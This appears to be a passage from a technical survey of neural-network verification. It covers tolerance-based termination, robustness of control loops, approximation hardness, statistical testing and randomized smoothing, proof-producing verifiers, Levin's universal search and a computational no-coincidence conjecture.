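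This version may run forever, because gradient descent can keep missing a violation however small the regions become. Anderson and colleagues fix this by returning x* as soon as F(x*) ≤ δ. Their termination argument assumes that each cut reduces a region's diameter by at least a factor λ < 1, and that the set of scores allowed by the bounds has a diameter smaller than K_N times that of the region. It then goes as follows:

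1. After k cuts, a region that began with diameter D has a diameter below λᵏ·D, so its set of possible scores has a diameter below K_N·λᵏ·D.
2. Once k exceeds log_λ(δ/(2·K_N·D)), that diameter is below δ/2.
3. If the search hasn't returned x*, the required label leads every other label by more than δ at x*.
4. Everywhere else in the region, each score differs from its value at x* by less than δ/2. The lead can therefore shrink by less than δ, and the required label stays ahead.
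5. The bounds prove the property on this region, so no further cut is necessary.

The argument works for any point x* that the search returns, so a poor search can slow Charon down but can't make it run forever. The theorem only guarantees that λ and K_N exist, and a time bound also requires their values. If Charon always halves the longest of d sides, any λ above √(1 − 3/(4d)) works. For five inputs between 0 and 1, K_N = 10 and δ = 0.1, the depth is then at most 76. That allows up to 2⁷⁶ regions (about 8 × 10²²), many more than the 312 million cells of the grid, although Charon can finish large regions early.

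Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 robustness problems for image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Each run could end only in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, whereas the earlier tool AI² could also finish without a conclusion. On the 585 problems that did not involve a convolutional network, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, two verifiers without a tolerance. Charon found 123 counterexamples, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal found none.

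Later ReLU verifiers such as αβ-CROWN don't need a tolerance to guarantee termination, because they split on neurons. VeRAPAk splits the input region, but it doesn't need a tolerance either, because it relies on the finite precision of computer arithmetic.

### Known and unknown margins

The same grid gives either kind of guarantee, depending on what we know before the run. Suppose the property holds with a margin m > 0, but we don't know m. We can run the grid with δ = 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on, until it returns "safe". Each run has a known length, and the first run with δ < m must succeed because f is then above δ at every centre, but we can't say in advance which run that will be. If f is negative somewhere, a fine enough grid will have a centre where f is negative, so the loop also ends, with a real counterexample. The loop can run forever only if the minimum of f is exactly 0.

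Not knowing m adds little work. Halving δ multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ, so the last run takes at least half of the total time. That run has a δ of at least m/2, and for small margins the loop needs at most about 2·(L/m)^d evaluations in total. This formula bounds the running time, but we can't evaluate it until the loop ends because it depends on m.

If we know in advance that the minimum is either above m or at most 0, we can run the grid once with δ = m. A centre with f ≤ m rules out a minimum above m, so a violation must exist. Both answers are exact, and the grid needs (L/2m)^d evaluations. We would need another source for this knowledge, such as a physical argument about the system. Without it, we can still state a tolerance and get the same bound, but a network that meets its specification by a small margin may get the answer "within δ".

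Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, study the unknown-margin case for general formulas. They call a formula robust if small changes to its functions never change whether it is true. The statement "sin x = 0 for some x between −1 and 1" is robust, because a slightly shifted sine curve still crosses zero there. "sin x = 1 for some x between 1 and 2" is true but not robust, because the curve only touches 1, and raising the 1 slightly leaves no solution. A quasi-decision procedure gives the right answer on every robust formula. On other formulas it may run forever, but it never gives a wrong answer. Their procedure tests the formula at a precision ε and halves ε until the test is conclusive, like the loop above.

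Franek and colleagues' procedure can also confirm equations, which δ-complete procedures can't. For "x = 0 for some x between −10 and 10", a δ-complete procedure can establish only that some x lies within δ of 0. Their procedure uses the topological degree, which in one dimension amounts to checking whether a continuous function has opposite signs at the two ends of an interval. If it does, the function must be 0 somewhere in between. A verifier could use this to prove that a control loop has an equilibrium, a state that the loop maps to itself, since this condition gives as many equations as unknowns. Their result doesn't apply when there are more unknowns than equations. They prove that no quasi-decision procedure can handle all such systems if it can access the functions only through interval bounds.

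Robustness in this sense also depends on how we write a formula. The formula "x − 1 = 0" has a robust solution between 0 and 2, but "x − 1 = 0 and x − 1 = 0" doesn't, because a perturbation may change the two copies differently.

### Control loops that stay safe under noise

A tolerance can give a time bound even for loops that run forever, where exact reachability is undecidable. In *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, Blanc and Bournez (2023) compare a loop with a noisy version whose steps may each be off by any amount below ε. They call the loop robust if it can exactly reach every state that the noisy version can reach however small ε > 0 is.

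Suppose a loop starts at 0.1, leaves its state unchanged and has a bad state at 0.9. The exact loop is safe, but any noise, however small, can push the state to 0.9 over enough steps, so the loop is not robust. If the loop instead halves its state at every step, it also halves the accumulated noise. With noise below 0.4 per step, the state never exceeds 0.8, so the loop stays safe by a margin of at least 0.1.

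Blanc and Bournez prove that reachability is decidable for robust loops on a bounded box if the step function has a Lipschitz constant L and computably maps rational states to rational states. They cover the box with small cubes of radius r. An arrow leads from one cube to another if the second cube comes within (L + 1)·r of where the loop sends the first cube's centre. The arrows include every possible step of the loop, even with noise below r. If no path of arrows leads from the starting state to the bad state, the loop is safe for all time. A program can try smaller and smaller cubes while it simulates the loop to look for a violation. For a robust loop, one of the two searches must succeed.

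The cubes that can be reached from the starting state by following the arrows form an invariant. Some safe loops have no invariant made of finitely many flat-sided regions, but under these conditions every loop that stays safe under some amount of noise has one, and this search finds it.

If we know how much noise ε the loop can withstand, we know how small the cubes must be. The proof requires r < ε/(2L + 2), which gives about ((L + 1)/ε)^d cubes for a state of d numbers between 0 and 1. With L = 2, ε = 0.01 and d = 3, that is about 27 million cubes. Searching the arrows between cubes covers any number of steps, so we can bound the running time without a horizon.

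Robustness alone implies no particular time limit. Blanc and Bournez also define robustness for Turing machines, and by their definition every machine that always halts is robust, including machines with enormous running times. But the problem is in PSPACE if a polynomial-time program can compute each step and the tolerable noise is at least 2^(−p(n)) for states of length n, where p is a known polynomial. The number of cubes may be exponential, but the search needs only polynomial memory because it doesn't store them all at once. Blanc (2026) proves in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that the problem is also PSPACE-hard under some further conditions, so a much better worst case is unlikely.

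These results are consistent with the undecidability proof for narrow networks with states between 0 and 1, because those networks store their tape in the digits of numbers, and any noise erases the later digits.

### Approximate verification is still hard

A tolerance gives a time bound, but that bound is probably still exponential in the worst case. Isac and colleagues cite a proof by Ruan and colleagues that computing the output range of a network with Lipschitz-continuous activations to within a tolerance is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a checker can confirm the answer "within δ" by running the network at a single grid point.

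We can adapt the translation of 3-SAT into networks to show why the tolerance doesn't remove the hardness. Let g be the sum of the outputs of all m clauses, minus 3m times the distance of each input from the nearer of 0 and 1. If the formula is satisfiable, g reaches m. Rounding each entry of an input to 0 or 1 changes the sum of the clauses by no more than the penalty it removes, so g doesn't fall. If the formula isn't satisfiable, at least one clause is false after rounding, so g is at most m − 1. The largest value of g is therefore either m or at most m − 1, so a verifier that checks whether g stays below m would still solve 3-SAT with any tolerance smaller than 1.

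A verifier can also approximate the robustness radius, the size of the smallest input change that alters the label. Weng and colleagues measure a change by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true radius for networks with n neurons, so none can guarantee to certify a fixed share of it. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9, although the theorem concerns growth as n increases. The proof encodes the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Weng and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refuted that hypothesis, so the bound is no longer supported, but the theorem relies only on P ≠ NP.

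Typical networks are much easier than these constructions. In the same paper, the fast algorithms certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values on small networks and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. They also handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on a single processor core. Nobody can guarantee such a factor in advance for an arbitrary network, but an attack can often establish one afterwards. If the verifier certifies a radius of 0.1 and an attack finds a violation at 0.15, the true radius is between the two, so the certified radius is within a factor of 1.5 of it.

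### Choosing δ

Gao and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the user, who should base it on the errors the system is meant to tolerate. For a physical system, measurements can suggest a value. If a sensor is off by up to 0.25 metres, a proof that depends on a millimetre of clearance is of little practical use. For a classifier, the scores have no natural unit. Multiplying all of them by 10 never changes a label, but it makes a tolerance of 0.1 ten times stricter. δ therefore means little unless we know how much scores usually differ.

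If the whole error falls on the side of "within δ", then "safe" always means that no violation exists, and a developer who wants a favourable verdict gains nothing by choosing a large δ. A large δ makes the run faster but may cause the verifier to reject a network with a small positive margin. Ruan and colleagues state an error of up to 2ε for their safety decision without restricting it to one side. Someone who uses their method and needs a proof should therefore compare the specification with the search's proven bound, not with the best value it found.

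When a verifier returns "within δ" together with a point, the user should first run the network on that point. If f is 0 or less there, the violation is real. If f is positive, the point doesn't show whether a violation exists, even nearby. If L is a Lipschitz constant for f, any violation is at least f/L away, but this gives no upper limit on the distance. The user can repeat the run with half the tolerance, which multiplies the worst-case number of grid cells by 32 for five inputs. For 784 inputs, restricting the region or retraining the network for a larger margin is usually more realistic.

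The user can also treat "within δ" as a failure. Gao and colleagues support this for physical systems, arguing that a system which a small perturbation would make unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". The argument is convincing if real disturbances are at least as large as δ. It doesn't apply to exact questions, such as whether two networks compute the same function. Equivalent networks have no margin, so a δ-complete verifier will return "δ-sat" for every δ. Gao and colleagues accept that one-sided errors are not directly useful for proving theorems. They suggest retrying with a smaller δ, which brings back the loop without a time bound.

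## Sampling: a fixed budget for a weaker claim

For a 784-pixel image, a grid that tolerates a stated error may need 10^1332 evaluations. If we only want to know how often the network fails, we can test it on random inputs instead, and a few thousand may be enough. We know the exact number of evaluations before we start. But the result applies to inputs from one distribution rather than every input in a region, and it has a small chance of being wrong.

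### How many tests are enough

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs from some distribution, and we draw n inputs from it independently. The chance that we see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at least ε, this chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). To keep it below a chosen α, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(1/α)/ε.

If that many tests show no failure, we can say with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below ε. For ε = α = 0.001, this takes 6,908 tests. For ε = 10⁻⁹ and the same α, it takes about 7 billion. At a million evaluations per second, the first set takes seven milliseconds and the second just under two hours.

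The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels or neurons, so it gives the same n for ACAS Xu and for a large image classifier. Raising the confidence by lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples n, whereas lowering ε by the same factor multiplies n by a million.

A confidence of 99.9% describes the test, not the network that passed it. It means a network with a failure rate of 0.001 or more has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. If someone tests 693 networks with a failure rate of exactly 0.001, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. A developer who keeps retraining and retesting until a network passes therefore can't claim 99.9% confidence.

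The test also rejects many good networks. One that fails on 0.05% of inputs, half the allowed rate, passes all 6,908 tests only about 3% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) instead estimates the failure rate from the share of failed tests, p̂, with a margin of error of z·√(p̂/n), where n is the number of tests and z depends on the confidence level. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.05% from the 0.1% limit with a 99.9% interval takes about 21,700 tests.

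In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply the zero-failure formula to software that estimates customers' ages at shop checkouts. For 95% confidence in failure rates below 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, they use 60, 600 and 1,500 minors. They set the age threshold after the test, just above the highest age the software assigned to any minor, and warn that this could make the software look too reliable. This wouldn't happen if the minors were sampled independently from real customers, because the chance that more than a share ε of all minors would be assigned ages above the highest of n estimates is again at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A more serious problem is that their simulated minors are spread evenly over the ages from 12 to 17. If most minors who try to buy restricted goods are 17, the software will fail more often in the shop than in the test.

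### Randomized smoothing

Local robustness covers every small change to an input, however unlikely, so random tests can't establish it for an ordinary network. Randomized smoothing gets around this by building a new classifier from the network. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label the network is most likely to give after we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.

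Suppose the network gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability p, where p is above ½. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier then returns A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof considers the network that would lose label A fastest as the input moves away from x:

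1. Move the input by a distance d. Among all networks that give A with probability p around x, the worst one divides the input space with a flat cut perpendicular to the move and gives A only on the near side.
2. For this network, only the noise along the direction of the move matters, and the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).
3. This stays above ½ as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. The proof assumes nothing about the network's size or architecture, so the method works for networks that are far too large for exact verification.

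Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p that is correct with probability 99.9%. If all n copies get the same label, this bound is α^(1/n), which is the zero-failure formula (1 − ε)ⁿ = α solved for 1 − ε. So even if a network always gives the same label, its radius can be at most about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

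Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took them 110 seconds. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 copies and needed 14 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. Their networks are much larger and include a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. They also introduce a variant, taking 23 seconds per image, in which a second smoothed network sets σ for each input. The certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region, which the second network's own certificate establishes.

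The following table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that each method classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

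The zero is due to the sample size, because 3.2σ is only 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Choosing σ for each image is a compromise between the two fixed values, not an improvement on both.

With α = 0.001, a million certificates may include about a thousand false ones. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without random error, describes even this rate as unacceptable where security is critical. When all copies agree, tripling the number of samples gives the same bound on p with an error chance of one in a billion, so the paper's other objection, that lowering the rate would require many more samples, is weak. The thousands of runs needed per input are a bigger obstacle, especially since the smoothed classifier also needs repeated runs to make an ordinary prediction. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues could predict a label in 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images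 because no label was far enough ahead.

Faster versions weaken the guarantee further. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once, approximate its behaviour near the input, and draw samples from the approximation. This is up to 494 times faster on small devices. They present the results as formal certificates, but their confidence interval covers only the sampling error. If the approximation overestimates p, the certified radius may be too large.

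Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick test that they calibrate on a set of sample inputs. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing used 2,000 runs per image and certified 70% of images. The quick test used 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and approved 56%. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed their label, but it gives no guarantee for any individual image. The attacker may choose any change within the radius, but the original inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

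### Certain bounds on a probability

We can also verify a claim about a probability without sampling error. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues does this by splitting the input space into boxes, with no time limit. Its guarantee of a verdict depends on the conditions on the threshold and the boundary mentioned in the first section. It also requires that the search eventually cut every dimension and return to every undecided box that has positive probability, and that the bounds on the network's output become exact as boxes shrink to points.

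Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the signs of neurons instead. Once a branch contains no unstable neurons, the network is linear there and the two bounds on the branch's probability coincide. The search therefore always ends, with at most 2ᵏ final branches for k neurons, even if the probability lies exactly at the threshold. The theorem assumes that each branch's probability can be computed exactly. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities by sampling, so their verdicts have a chance of error, which is below one in ten thousand for nearly all problems.

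Which way of splitting works better depends on the number of inputs. With a two-minute limit, the box-splitting algorithm settled 92% of problems on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, while splitting on neurons settled 48%. On a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and ten hidden layers of 256 neurons, box splitting settled 17% and splitting on neurons 97%. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also splits the input space, but uses the probability density and the location of the safety boundary to place its cuts.

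Any exact method is likely to have a hard worst case. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof that computing the probability exactly is #P-complete even for uniformly distributed inputs, which makes it as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Sampling avoids this difficulty because the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/α)/(2d²) samples are enough to estimate any probability to within d with confidence 1 − α. For d = α = 0.001, that is 3.8 million runs. Bounds that hold with certainty are more useful when failures must be extremely rare, because a verifier may be able to prove a whole region safe at once, while sampling needs billions of runs to support a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁹.

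### What random tests miss

Suppose a network has nine inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only when all nine are above 0.9. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the failure rate is 10⁻⁹, and 6,908 random tests will almost certainly find no failures. The guarantee still holds, because it only puts the failure rate below 0.001. But if the network handles a billion such inputs a day, it will fail about once a day.

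Billions of tests are feasible for a small network on its own, but not for the system around it. If each test is an hour of operation, 7 billion tests take nearly 800,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software requires. Statistical testing can support less extreme targets. The assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). About 46,000 tests support that limit with 99% confidence under the zero-failure formula.

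Aircraft are harder to certify by testing because they fly far more often in service than in tests. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates that one type of aircraft may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000. Even without a failure, 1,000 flights rule out only failure rates above 0.7% per flight, at 99.9% confidence. The paper argues that certification needs to cover only the first six months of a small fleet, whose record then supports the next six months of a larger one. This argument also relies on separate evidence, from how engineers developed and checked the software, that the software probably has no faults.

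These calculations assume independent tests. Suppose a developer tests a driving system on 6,900 video frames, 100 from each of 69 drives. If the frames within a drive always succeed or fail together, the developer has 69 independent tests, which rule out only failure rates above 10%.

The tests must also match the conditions of use, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often don't. In the nine-input example, suppose the inputs in operation lie between 0.8 and 1 rather than between 0 and 1. Each input is above 0.9 half the time, so the failure rate rises from one in a billion to one in 512. If no set of inputs is more than r times as likely in operation as in the test, we can multiply the test's limit on the failure rate by r to get a limit for operation. Here r is 5⁹, or about 2 million, so a limit of 0.001 from the test becomes about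 2,000, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

No such r exists for an adversary who can choose any input. Someone who knows where the nine-input network fails can set every input to 0.95 and make it fail every time, even though it fails on only one in a billion random inputs. Cryptographic results also show how to build networks with hidden behaviour that no efficient test of inputs and outputs can detect.

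Randomized smoothing protects against an adversary within its certified radius R, apart from the chance α of a false certificate. The verifier draws fresh noise after the adversary has chosen the input, and the theorem covers every change smaller than R. An adversary may still be able to make the classifier abstain within that radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than R can bring the leading label's probability so close to ½ that a small sample can't determine which label is ahead.

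## Certificates: unknown time to find, known time to check

A random test that finds a failure also produces the input on which the network failed. That input is a certificate, a record that a separate program can check without repeating the search. Anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on the input, however long the search took. For an ACAS Xu network, one run takes about 13,000 multiplications, well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer. A certificate can also show that no failure exists. The time to find a certificate may be unpredictable, but once we have one, we know its length and can usually estimate how long the check will take.

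### A proof with two leaves

The two-neuron network from the first section has h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x) and f = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, with x between −1 and 1. To prove that f stays above 0, we have to show that no x in this range gives f ≤ 0. Since x + 1 is never negative, h₁ always equals x + 1. Any violation would therefore have to satisfy f ≤ 0 and two equations:

E₁: x + 1 − h₁ = 0
E₂: h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 − f = 0

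A split on h₂ leaves two cases, which are the leaves of the proof tree:

- If h₂ is inactive, it equals 0. Adding E₁ and E₂ gives x + 1.5 − h₂ − f = 0. But x is at least −1 and f is at most 0, so the left side is at least 0.5.
- If h₂ is active, it equals x, which gives a third equation, E₃: x − h₂ = 0. Computing E₁ + E₂ − E₃ gives 1.5 − f = 0, but the left side is at least 1.5.

The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for each leaf, (1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). A checker confirms that the equations describe the network, that the leaves cover both states of h₂, and that each sum contradicts the bounds. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the multipliers.

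Such multipliers always exist because, by Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, some combination of the equations contradicts the bounds. Each leaf therefore needs only one number per equation. The same property can have proofs of different lengths. With the linear relaxation from the section on ReLU networks, h₂ is at most (x + 1)/2, so f is at least x/2 + 1. A verifier that uses this relaxation needs no split, so its proof has a single leaf.

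### Verifiers that produce proofs

Verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, and most use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Running the network exposes a false counterexample, but it can't show that a "safe" result is wrong in the same way. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by extending the verifier Marabou to record a proof tree as it searches. Marabou's linear-programming method already combines equations until they contradict a bound, so it only has to keep track of the multipliers used to combine them.

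They tested it on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "safe" for 113 of them, with proofs containing a total of over 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 of the proofs. A slower solver with exact arithmetic then settled each of the 77 in under 20 seconds and confirmed Marabou's verdicts, although Marabou's multipliers were wrong. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took about a third as long as finding them. However, Marabou simplifies each question before it starts recording, so checking these proofs would not reveal a bug in the simplification.

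The proofs can be very large because a verifier stores thousands of intermediate bounds as lemmas, each with its own multipliers, and never uses most of them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. They also remove some of the remaining lemmas when the contradiction holds without them. For example, if a combination that must equal 0 has an upper bound of −2, they can remove lemmas as long as this raises the bound by less than 2 in total. The table gives averages before and after minimization. A proof vector is the list of multipliers for one leaf or lemma.

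| Benchmark | Proof vectors | Verification (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66 → 8.2 |
| Cersyve | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 14 → 2.8 |
| CORA | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 → 34,847 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robotics | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 15 → 16 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

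On the CORA benchmark, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Each vector took about 33 milliseconds to check, 150 times as long as on ACAS Xu. The CORA network has 1,750 neurons, compared with 300 for ACAS Xu, so each vector is longer and multiplies a larger table of equations. Predicting checking time therefore requires knowing both the length of the proof and the size of the network.

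With 16 gigabytes of memory and a five-hour limit, the original method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions. Deleting unused lemmas during the search eliminated these failures and raised the number of solved questions from 123 to 151, but the method still ran out of time on the other 29. *PICID* (2025) uses the proofs to speed up the search through a technique called clause learning. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the verifier identifies which earlier choices caused it and avoids that combination elsewhere.

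The checker is also a program and could have bugs, but it is small enough to verify formally. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in the theorem prover Imandra and a machine-checked proof of the version of Farkas' lemma it relies on.

Certificates can serve purposes other than saving time. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show a customer that a network has a property without revealing its weights. For a network with two layers of 20 ReLU neurons, CROWN, a fast but incomplete verifier, needs 0.13 milliseconds to establish robustness around an image. Producing the zero-knowledge proof takes 22.8 seconds, and checking it takes 0.97 seconds, about 7,000 times as long as running CROWN again. But both times are very predictable. Across 97 images, the standard deviation of the checking time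 was a hundredth of a second, presumably because these proofs record a fixed calculation instead of a search.

### How long a safety proof can be

Branch and bound always produces a proof for a safe ReLU network, but some networks require exponentially many leaves. For example, suppose a network has n inputs between 0 and 1, where n is odd, and a violation requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1 and their sum to be n/2. Two ReLU neurons per input can express this by computing its distance from ½, as in the proof of NP-hardness. No violation exists, because a sum of 0s and 1s is a whole number and n/2 isn't.

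A search that splits on neurons can't use that argument. Each split sets one input to 0 or 1, while the linear relaxation lets the remaining inputs take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxed problem still has a solution until the search has set at least (n − 1)/2 inputs to the same value. Every branch therefore has at least (n − 1)/2 splits, and the tree has at least 2^((n−1)/2) leaves. For 201 inputs, that is about 10³⁰ leaves, which would take 4 × 10¹⁶ years to check at a million per second. Robert Jeroslow gave the corresponding example for integer programming in 1974.

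In a proof system that can handle whole numbers, the proof for this network takes only a few lines. Finding a proof system that gives every safe ReLU network a proof of polynomial length would be much harder, because it would show that NP = coNP, as Isac and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. "Is this network safe?" belongs to coNP because a counterexample proves a "no", and it is one of the hardest problems in the class. If NP = coNP, the "yes" answers would have short proofs too. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, but nobody has disproved it.

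For control loops without a time limit, the certificate of a violation is the sequence of states that leads to the bad state. No computable function of the loop's size bounds the length of this sequence, because reachability is undecidable.

Safety proofs have no computable limit either, even if we consider only loops that have one. Suppose we could compute, for every loop, a length L such that a loop with any safety proof at all has one of at most L symbols. By trying every string up to that length, a procedure D could always determine whether a safety proof exists. We can turn D against itself:

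1. Take programs that print 0 or 1 if they halt, and translate them into loops whose bad state is printing 1.
2. If a program prints 0, the record of its run proves that it never prints 1, so D must answer "yes". If it prints 1, a sound proof system has no safety proof for it, so D must answer "no".
3. Write a program that applies D to its own code, then prints 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

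Either answer is wrong for this program, so D can't exist. Some loops do have a short safety proof, an invariant that a verifier can check over a single step, but we can't tell from a loop's size whether it has one.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a certificate search that is at most a constant factor slower than any other program for the same task. It runs all possible programs in parallel, checks their outputs and stops at the first valid certificate.

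The search uses a programming language in which programs are strings of bits and no program is the beginning of another. In round i, it gives each program of length ℓ ≤ i a total of 2^(i−ℓ) steps to work on the network and specification, so short programs get more time than long ones. If a program outputs an input for the network, the search runs the network on it to check whether the network violates the specification there.

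The condition on the language ensures that round i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total. If some program of ℓ bits would find a counterexample in t steps, including the check, the search needs fewer than

4 · 2^ℓ · t

steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. The factor 2^ℓ is the price of not knowing which program to run. It doesn't depend on the network, so theorists call it a constant, but for a program of only 125 bytes it is already about 10³⁰¹.

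P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If P = NP, Levin's search finds counterexamples to ReLU specifications in polynomial time whenever they exist. A polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a counterexample exists would be enough to find one. We would use it to check whether a violation exists with the first neuron active. If so, we would fix that neuron as active, and otherwise as inactive, then repeat with the next neuron. After all k neurons, we would have a complete activation pattern, and one linear program would produce the input. This procedure is a program of fixed length, so Levin's search eventually runs it long enough to finish.

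Anyone could implement Levin's search today, without knowing whether P = NP. It might already be a polynomial-time algorithm for finding counterexamples, but we could not compute its time bound, because we don't know the length of the best program or the polynomial that limits its running time. If the network is safe, the search never ends. A short certificate of safety would require more than P = NP being true. One such certificate would be a proof that a particular polynomial-time algorithm is correct, together with a record of the algorithm's run.

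### Would an answer to P versus NP help?

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow argues that either answer could leave practice unchanged. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing solvers continue to work well on the problems people care about.

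A polynomial algorithm for network verification could still be too slow to use. One that takes k¹⁰⁰ steps for k neurons would take about 10²⁴⁸ steps on the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, far more than the 10⁹⁰ cases of plain enumeration. Although verification is NP-complete, αβ-CROWN settled 99.9% of one benchmark of convolutional networks within its time limit, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't make those instances harder.

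Fortnow expects that P ≠ NP and that he won't live to see a proof, by a person or a machine. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue for computations that use only addition and multiplication, but Fortnow explains that the proof has no method for handling ordinary computation. Bettors were more optimistic. On a prediction market, the odds that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*), which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

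### Explanations that may exist

The example with 201 inputs has no violation for a simple reason, although its branch-and-bound proof is enormous. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested more generally that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, turned this idea into a precise conjecture, which Eric Neyman presented in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

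The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map each string of 3n bits to a different string of 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. We therefore expect about 2ⁿ exceptions to P, and the chance of having none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. A circuit with property P almost certainly has some structure that explains it. For example, the circuit might do nothing but flip the last bit.

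The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads a circuit C and a piece of advice π, such that:

- if C has property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. V doesn't have to be sound. It may accept explanations for circuits that lack the property, as long as it does so for at most 1% of random circuits. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would imply NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-complete. Some V might meet the weaker requirement even if NP and coNP differ.

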